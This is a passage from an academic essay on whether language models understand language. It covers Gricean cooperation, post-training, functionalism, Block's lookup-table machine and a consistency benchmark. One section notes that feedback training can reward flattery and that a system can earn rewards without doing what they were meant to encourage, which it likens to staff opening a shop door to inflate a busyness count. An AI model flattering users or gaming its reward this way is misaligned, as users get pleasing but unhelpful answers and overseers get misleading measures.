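The parallel about helpfulness addresses the interaction objection most directly. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation works because people expect one another to cooperate by being relevant, truthful, brief and clear. This expectation lets listeners infer more than a speaker says. In an example from Beuls and Van Eecke, a colleague mentions that the laboratory door was locked this morning. The listener infers that it is usually unlocked, because otherwise the colleague would have little reason to mention it.

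Goldberg argues that post-training for helpfulness gives models something very close to Gricean cooperation. *Lessons from LLMs for Human Language* (Goldberg, 2026) revises several of the parallels but still pairs Grice's requirement of relevance with training on human feedback.

The comparison fits how a chatbot answers well, because people who rank responses tend to prefer relevant and accurate ones. It fits less well with understanding what someone says, which requires the listener to infer why the speaker said it. Post-training rewards such inferences only when they lead to an answer that people prefer. It can also reward flattery, which may please people without helping them.

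When Goldberg tested GPT-4 in March 2023, she found signs that it could infer intentions. She asked what she might mean if she pointed to a bicycle outside a house and winked at a friend, and the model gave a sensible interpretation. It also explained why someone might shout *fire!* or *coffee!* Beuls and Van Eecke cite studies from about the same time in which models did poorly at such inferences, so Goldberg's few examples cannot show how reliable GPT-4 was. Her bicycle question also described the gesture in words, whereas a child has to notice the finger, follow it to the right object and realise that the adult is pointing for the child's benefit.

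### The surgeon riddle

One of Goldberg's tests went wrong in an informative way. It drew on a well-known riddle in which a boy is taken to hospital after a car crash that killed his father. The surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. People are sometimes puzzled until they realise that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

Paul Mainwood, a Twitter user, removed the puzzle from the story by telling ChatGPT that the driver was the boy's biological father and the surgeon was his adoptive father. ChatGPT still replied that the surgeon was the boy's mother. When Goldberg gave GPT-4 a similar prompt, it answered that the surgeon was the boy's "adopted mother".

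Goldberg says the models make this mistake because they rely on associations with the original riddle, and that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many pairs of animals Moses took on the ark, many people fail to notice that it was Noah. Two of her colleagues, whom she calls brilliant, also missed the change in the surgeon story. The error is therefore weak evidence that a system has no understanding at all, and a result from early 2023 is a poor guide to current models.

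The riddle shows how a system can appear to read intentions without doing so. Most people who begin a story about a surgeon and an injured boy want the usual answer, so giving it will normally seem perceptive. Only an unusual question reveals whether the listener has considered what this particular speaker wants to know. Goldberg's colleagues could presumably have seen the point once someone drew their attention to the adoptive father, so a good test of a model would continue the conversation after the first mistake.

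### Whether chatbots use language

In *Large language models have learned to use language*, the psychologist Gary Lupyan agrees with usage-based linguists that language users aim to do things, such as inferring what people are thinking, communicating goals so that people can work together, and persuading others to act. He also observes that models trained only on prediction are poor conversation partners. The public took little interest in GPT-3 but was astonished by ChatGPT, a version with further training. If he is right, this post-training gave the models much of their ability to use what they had already learned.

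Post-training resembles a child's learning in one respect, in that people's responses to an utterance affect what the learner says later. But people who rank a model's answers usually do not need the information in them. Much of the training does not involve a person, because developers train a second model to predict people's rankings and this model supplies the rewards.

A system can earn such a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Beuls and Van Eecke compare this to judging how busy a shop is by how often its door opens. The measure is good until the owner rewards the staff for it, because they may then start opening and closing the door themselves. Beuls and Van Eecke doubt that any measure of something as varied as human communication could completely avoid this problem.

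Training on tasks whose results can be checked, such as repairing a program, is closer to the experiment with the tutor. A model that misinterprets the instructions will probably earn no reward, so the reward depends partly on whether the model understood the request. The instructions and the program also form a limited shared situation, although there may be nobody waiting for the result during training.

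In conversation, a language model responds to a person with a purpose. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to shorten a letter, complains that it has removed the apology, and gets a version that restores it. The user's reaction has changed how the model interprets the request. But the model's parameters normally stay the same, so the next conversation begins without the correction unless the software saves a note or the developers later train on the conversation. A child who is misunderstood, by contrast, may speak differently from then on.

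The model's lack of lasting change is a good reason to say that it is not learning as a child does, but it is weak evidence that the model is not using language. Some people with severe amnesia cannot form new lasting memories, yet they can still use language to hold a conversation.

Bunzeck and colleagues would reply that using language means acting in the social world, which they say language models cannot do. Having an effect on people is not enough to count as social action, since a smoke alarm can empty a building. But a chatbot can adjust its advice to what a particular person says and wants, whereas the alarm does not change its response when someone explains that they only burnt the toast. This is a limited form of social action, even if the chatbot has no needs of its own and its aims come from its training and instructions.

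Daily conversation is therefore language use in Lupyan's sense. When a chatbot responds successfully to corrections, that is evidence that it can recognise some intentions. It is much weaker evidence for the usage-based account of learning, because the model had learned most of its constructions before anyone replied to it.

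## Whether understanding requires learning or processing as humans do

Language models learn from far more text than children hear, their design owes little to psychology, and they learn most of their constructions before anyone replies to them. Someone could accept all this and still think that models understand language. To rule that out, a critic has to argue as follows:

1. Language models do not learn or process language as people do.
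2. Nothing can understand a language unless it learns or processes it as people do.
3. So language models do not understand language.

Studies of word counts, reading times and attention can support the first statement. But no measurement of a model could establish that understanding requires a human process, because that is a claim about what understanding is and needs a separate argument.

The critic's argument depends on the philosophical claim that only a humanlike process could be understanding at all. This claim is easy to overlook because people also ask for cognitive plausibility for two other reasons. A psychologist who proposes a language model as a theory of human speakers has to show that it works as they do. An examiner who suspects that a model has memorised its answers may look for a humanlike process as evidence that it hasn't.

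The psychologist's demand can be reasonable even if the philosopher is wrong. To work out 52 − 27, many American children borrow a ten and subtract 7 from 12 and 2 from 4. Children in some other countries learn to add ten to both numbers and subtract 7 from 12 and 3 from 5. Both groups get 25. A theory that American children use the second method would be false, but the children who do use it can still understand subtraction. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) likewise separates the question of whether a machine processes information as people do from whether it is intelligent or has a mind.

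### Different materials and methods

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues reject the philosopher's view in one sentence, saying that cognitive plausibility is not a prerequisite for generating and understanding language. They suggest that models may be moving towards an efficient way of processing language that is unlike ours. Models already generate language, so this is clearly possible for generation, but whether it is possible for understanding is the point in dispute. They do not conclude that models understand everything they process, and later in the chapter they write that models seem to fail at tasks that require some reasoning or understanding.

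Functionalism offers an argument for their position. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, which consists of what brings the state about, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to. In the simplest version, which Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, traces to Hilary Putnam's work in 1967, mental states are like the states in a machine table. A ticket gate has a very short table:

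| State of the gate | Someone inserts a ticket | Someone pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | it unlocks | it stays locked |
| Unlocked | it stays unlocked | it lets the person through and locks |

The table fully describes what it is for the gate to be unlocked without specifying what the gate is made of, so engineers could build the gate with springs or with a computer chip. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Putnam applied the idea to pain, which an octopus presumably feels although its brain is very different from ours. If understanding is also a matter of causal roles, it could occur in a computer.

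Functionalism supports the case for understanding in language models less than this suggests, because it allows any material but still requires the right causal roles. Whether a model has them depends on how much the role of understanding includes, which functionalism does not settle. A text-only model may qualify if understanding *ball* means drawing the right conclusions from sentences about balls, but not if it also means looking towards a ball when someone mentions one.

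A difference in method need not rule out understanding either. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines that we meet Martians, learn their languages, trade with them and enjoy their films, and that psychologists then discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. He compares this to a difference in engineering design. One machine might draw inferences by applying rules directly to English sentences, while another might first translate the sentences into an artificial language with a clearer logical structure, which makes the rules simpler but adds the work of translation. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that Martians are intelligent because they differ from us in many such ways. His verdict carries some weight because he does not think that behaviour alone is enough for intelligence.

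A critic could still define understanding as something only a human brain can do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, object that this would make it logically impossible for a computer to share any human ability, leaving experiments nothing to test. They recommend describing abilities in terms of algorithms, without mentioning hardware. They accept that research must start from human abilities, since people are the only undisputed users of language and models learn from human text. But they use those abilities as a guide to what to look for, without requiring every system to match them.

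### Constructions as social conventions

A construction grammarian might reply that language, unlike subtraction, depends on people's customs. *He baked her a muffin* implies an intended gift only because English speakers use the pattern that way. On this view, constructions exist only in communities of people who have bodies, live among the things they talk about and expect one another to follow shared conventions, so a model that reproduced the forms would not be using constructions.

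In *Is construction grammar cognitive?*, Silvennoinen (2023, in the journal *Constructions*) defends the social part of this view. He argues that constructions are conventions shared by a community and should not be defined as mental representations. He mainly disputes Goldberg's 2006 definition, on which speakers store a pattern as a construction if it is unpredictable or frequent enough. Nobody can say how frequent is enough, because a single encounter may leave a strong memory. Goldberg has since accepted that point, but Silvennoinen notes that the older definition remains influential.

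Speakers of the same language can also have different mental rules. Polish masculine nouns take either *-a* or *-u* in the genitive singular. In experiments by the linguist Ewa Dąbrowska, some Polish speakers gave all invented masculine nouns the same ending, while others chose according to whether the noun referred to something animate. A third group relied on finer distinctions of meaning, and some showed no clear pattern.

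The Polish result is a problem for the view that understanding requires human processing, because it suggests there is no single human process for a model to match. A critic can reply that Polish speakers are still much more like one another than like a transformer. That is true, but the critic then has to explain how much difference from human processing rules out understanding, and why.

Silvennoinen answers the question in his title with a cautious yes. He says many studies based on large collections of text stay at what Marr called the computational level. Their evidence shows which conventions a community has, and therefore what a speaker's mind must be able to do. It does not show how any individual mind does it, although construction grammarians often write as if it did. He says people reproduce their community's conventions by whatever cognitive means they can.

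If he is right, construction grammarians who study corpora have less reason to demand cognitive plausibility from a model, since their own theory does not describe the steps in a speaker's mind. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues mention a related limitation of Jonathan Dunn's program, which extracts constructions from text by many people and so combines their grammars. A language model does the same on a much larger scale, so it represents any one speaker's grammar poorly but may represent a community's conventions well. Linguists who do make claims about individual minds still need psychological evidence, and Silvennoinen wants them to meet a higher standard than they often do.

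Ronald Langacker, a founder of cognitive linguistics, closely connects the meaning of an expression with the mental and even neural state of the person using it. If meaning were such a state, a system without a human brain could not have it. Silvennoinen replies that people use constructions because others can recognise what they mean, so meanings must be shared. In one recorded conversation, Jen tells Ivy that she has heard Ivy is working the next day. Ivy confirms it, and Jen says *oh*. Jen has apparently learned nothing new, but by saying *oh* she presents Ivy's answer as news, whatever is going on in her mind.

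A chatbot could use *oh* in the same conventional way without having a human mental state, so its saying *oh* is not evidence that it has just learned something.

Bodies may still matter for some kinds of understanding, such as recognising a coconut, but a system could come to do that with a camera. It is harder to decide whether a model can belong to a community. That depends more on how the model interacts with people than on whether it processes sentences as they do.

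### A machine that looks up its answers

People who test language models have a better reason than philosophers to care about a model's inner workings, because good answers can come from a process that nobody would call understanding. The philosopher Michael Dummett wrote in 1976 that a robot that behaved like a speaker would have as much claim to knowledge of meaning as a person, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Block, however, devised an imaginary machine to show that behaviour is not enough for understanding.

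1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. To give that side a consistent personality, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
2. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence.
3. The judge answers. The machine finds the conversations that begin with these three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

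Block's machine replies sensibly to anything the judge types, so it would pass an hour-long Turing test. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. He compares this to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The resulting games are brilliant but aren't evidence of the player's own brilliance.

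Nobody could build such a machine. If the judge had a choice of only 1,000 sentences at each of 50 turns, the programmers would need replies for 1,000⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, different sequences. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block needs the machine to be possible only in principle to show that sensible behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence. But a real model that answers well in a long, unfamiliar conversation cannot be using a complete list of replies.

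Block's example supports the examiner, not the philosopher. His machine only retrieves other people's replies, which would count equally against a human's claim to understand. Block himself mentions someone who memorises replies in Chinese without understanding them. He explicitly requires only that intelligent behaviour not come from certain kinds of process, and allows that many other kinds might produce it. He cannot say exactly what his machine lacks, though he suggests it may be the ability to apply general principles of learning and problem-solving. We can still judge that the machine lacks intelligence, just as we can tell that a paper clip isn't alive without having a good definition of life.

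Block denies that, by this reasoning, a machine's intelligence always belongs to its programmers. If people gave a machine general ways to learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents. Language models are closer to that case than to the lookup table, because nobody wrote their replies in advance. But a model can reproduce a passage it has memorised, and then the thinking behind that reply was someone else's.

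*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later article, disputes Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. One apparent weakness is that the machine would know nothing about events after the programmers finished their list. Block had already answered that an intelligent castaway like Robinson Crusoe would not know about them either. The disagreement matters less for existing models, because researchers can both test a model's behaviour on sentences it was not trained on and examine its inner process.

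Looking inside a network is sometimes necessary because it may contain both stored answers and a general method. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The transformers developed a method that worked for any pair of numbers, but stored answers to the training problems interfered with it. The transformers did well on new problems only after further training removed most of the stored answers. Before then, anyone judging them only by their scores would have missed the general method.

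Millière and Rathkopf use the term mechanistic chauvinism for the assumption that a model's method cannot be general if it differs from ours. They contrast a huge table of memorised sums, which would fail on any sum not in the table, with a general algorithm for addition that no human uses. A model with the algorithm can add, so anyone assessing a model should ask whether its method works for new cases. Resemblance to a human method is useful evidence that it does, since human methods often work for new cases, but the model's own success on such cases is more direct evidence.

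### Mistakes and fair comparisons

Firestone warns against inferring from a model's strange mistakes that its successes must also be hollow, as critics often do. The warning rests on a distinction between competence, what a system knows or can do, and performance, how it behaves. In experiments, for example, babies look longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. They still drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may be only because they can't control their hands well.

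Fairer tests can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so researchers tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar, so he differed from a human child in more than vocal anatomy.

Firestone applies the idea to image-recognition networks. One had confidently labelled a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle, an answer that seems less absurd given that the network could only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people such images and a few of the same labels, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. But nine networks did little or no better than guessing at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task that people find trivial, and Firestone found no limitation in the test that could explain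 this difference.

Language models should be judged with the same care. According to Millière and Rathkopf, people tend to overlook factors that can hide an ability, a bias they call auxiliary oversight. They describe a study by Yair Lakretz and colleagues in which people chose verbs better than models did in sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

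The amount of computation can matter too. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat an internal step many times before it answers. In one test sentence, someone making small lamps had to buy larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to identify whether that was the jars or the glow sticks meant to fit inside them. After a few repetitions it favoured *jars*, and after more it favoured *glow sticks*, the correct answer. Its parameters had not changed, so the early error did not show that the model was unable to answer correctly.

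Researchers risk using such explanations to excuse every failure. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models could solve analogies between strings of letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting, which models did badly. But keeping track of positions is arguably part of grasping the analogy.

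Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the failure comes from the same parts of the system that explain its successes. If other parts cause the failure, the ability may be intact. The test is sensible, but researchers rarely know enough about how a large model works to apply it. Until they do, a claim that something is hiding an ability is most convincing when removing the supposed obstacle restores performance, as in Lampinen's experiment.

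Comparisons can also be unfair because researchers overestimate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging other systems against an inflated idea of human ability. Understanding should not require passing a test that most people would fail, any more than it should require having a human brain.

### Whether competent use is enough

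In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Gary Lupyan criticizes a test that some linguists gave language models. They asked the models to draw a tree diagram, following Chomsky's Minimalist theory of syntax, for *The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John*, which is missing a verb. When the models failed, the linguists concluded that the models lacked fundamental principles of linguistic structure. Lupyan replies that his five-year-old is a highly competent user of language but cannot draw a tree diagram or explain why a sentence is ungrammatical.

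Lupyan judges a system by what it can do with language, so if a competent system does not fit a theory of syntax, he counts that as a problem for the theory. He cites an experiment in which models passed the Turing test. He also finds it hard to believe that ChatGPT's users, 800 million a week when he wrote, could all mistake parroting for competent use.

Lupyan also reports that models can make some explicit judgments about language. In work with Jennifer Hu and others, GPT-4 was better than people at judging whether sentences followed standard grammar. In an informal experiment, he asked people and GPT-5 to write grammatical sentences with as little meaning as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Raters found the human and GPT-5 sentences about equally meaningless. Models without post-training struggled with this task, but a small amount of further training seemed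 to be enough for them to do it, even though that training included no examples of grammatical judgments.

Lupyan ends by comparing language models to the bears in *Bears Discover Fire*, a 1990 short story by Terry Bisson in which bears learn to keep fires going through the winter. People could insist that bears cannot control fire and that this must be a trick, or they could admit that they were wrong about bears or about what controlling fire takes. Lupyan thinks we face the same choice with language models.

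A sceptic can answer that we agree on what fire is. If it burns wood and keeps a bear warm, it is a fire, however the bear lit it. But we do not agree that understanding is whatever produces competent conversation, and Block's machine, which would satisfy anyone who judged it only by its replies, is a reason to think it isn't.

Popularity is weak evidence as well. Block describes a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by searching for keywords. If someone typed *My father is afraid of everybody*, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. But the program rarely fooled people who set out to test it, whereas current models can respond sensibly to many attempts to trick them.

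Futrell and Mahowald agree with Lupyan. They find it hard to maintain that the leading models do not understand language at all, even if the models understand it differently from people. Lupyan's argument is strong against tests that competent speakers would fail. To support the stronger conclusion that the models understand language, it needs evidence that they are not simply retrieving answers. Experiments with invented words and with constructions removed from the training text provide some of that evidence, but they also show where models fail to generalise.

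### Consistency

A model can answer a question correctly by luck, but one that understands the question should also answer correctly when someone repeats it or changes its details. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this with 544 questions in groups of four, each made up of an original question and three variants that require the same skill. The skills include counting objects in a picture, following simple rules and recognising sarcasm. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

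The strictest score estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. For a single question with c correct answers out of six, the probability that four answers drawn at random are all correct is:

consistency = number of ways to choose 4 of the c correct answers / number of ways to choose 4 of 6

A question scores 15/15, or 1, if all six answers are correct, but only 5/15, or one third, if five are. A group's score is the product of the scores for its four questions. A model that made one mistake in 24 answers would therefore have a single-try accuracy of 96% but a group score of 33%.

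| Model | Single-try accuracy | All four questions, four times each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five most consistent models averaged 85.8% on the strict score. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

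Occasional mistakes on a question that a model usually answers correctly are weak evidence that it does not understand, since models normally choose tokens partly at random and people make slips too. Repeated failure on one variant of a question is stronger evidence. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same variant of one question about spatial relations. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three variants combined. The models evidently had a method that worked for most variants but was less general than the skill the question was meant to test.

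Most of the failures reflect problems with vision more than with language. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and the nine most consistent models scored between 83% and 97% on groups without images. In 8% of wrong answers, models answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail or a false assumption, much as earlier models did with the surgeon riddle. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores underestimate how reliable models are on ordinary questions.

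Perfect consistency would not prove understanding, because Block's lookup table would also give a sensible reply every time. Understanding cannot require perfect consistency either, since people do not achieve it on these questions. Four people answered each original question once and were right 80.3% of the time. The figure rose to 90.8% after Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that two or more of the four got wrong. When asked about an event that had never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. People and models also found different things hard, with people doing worst on logical deduction, which models nearly always got right. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to repeat questions or try the variants, so nobody knows how people would do on the strict score.
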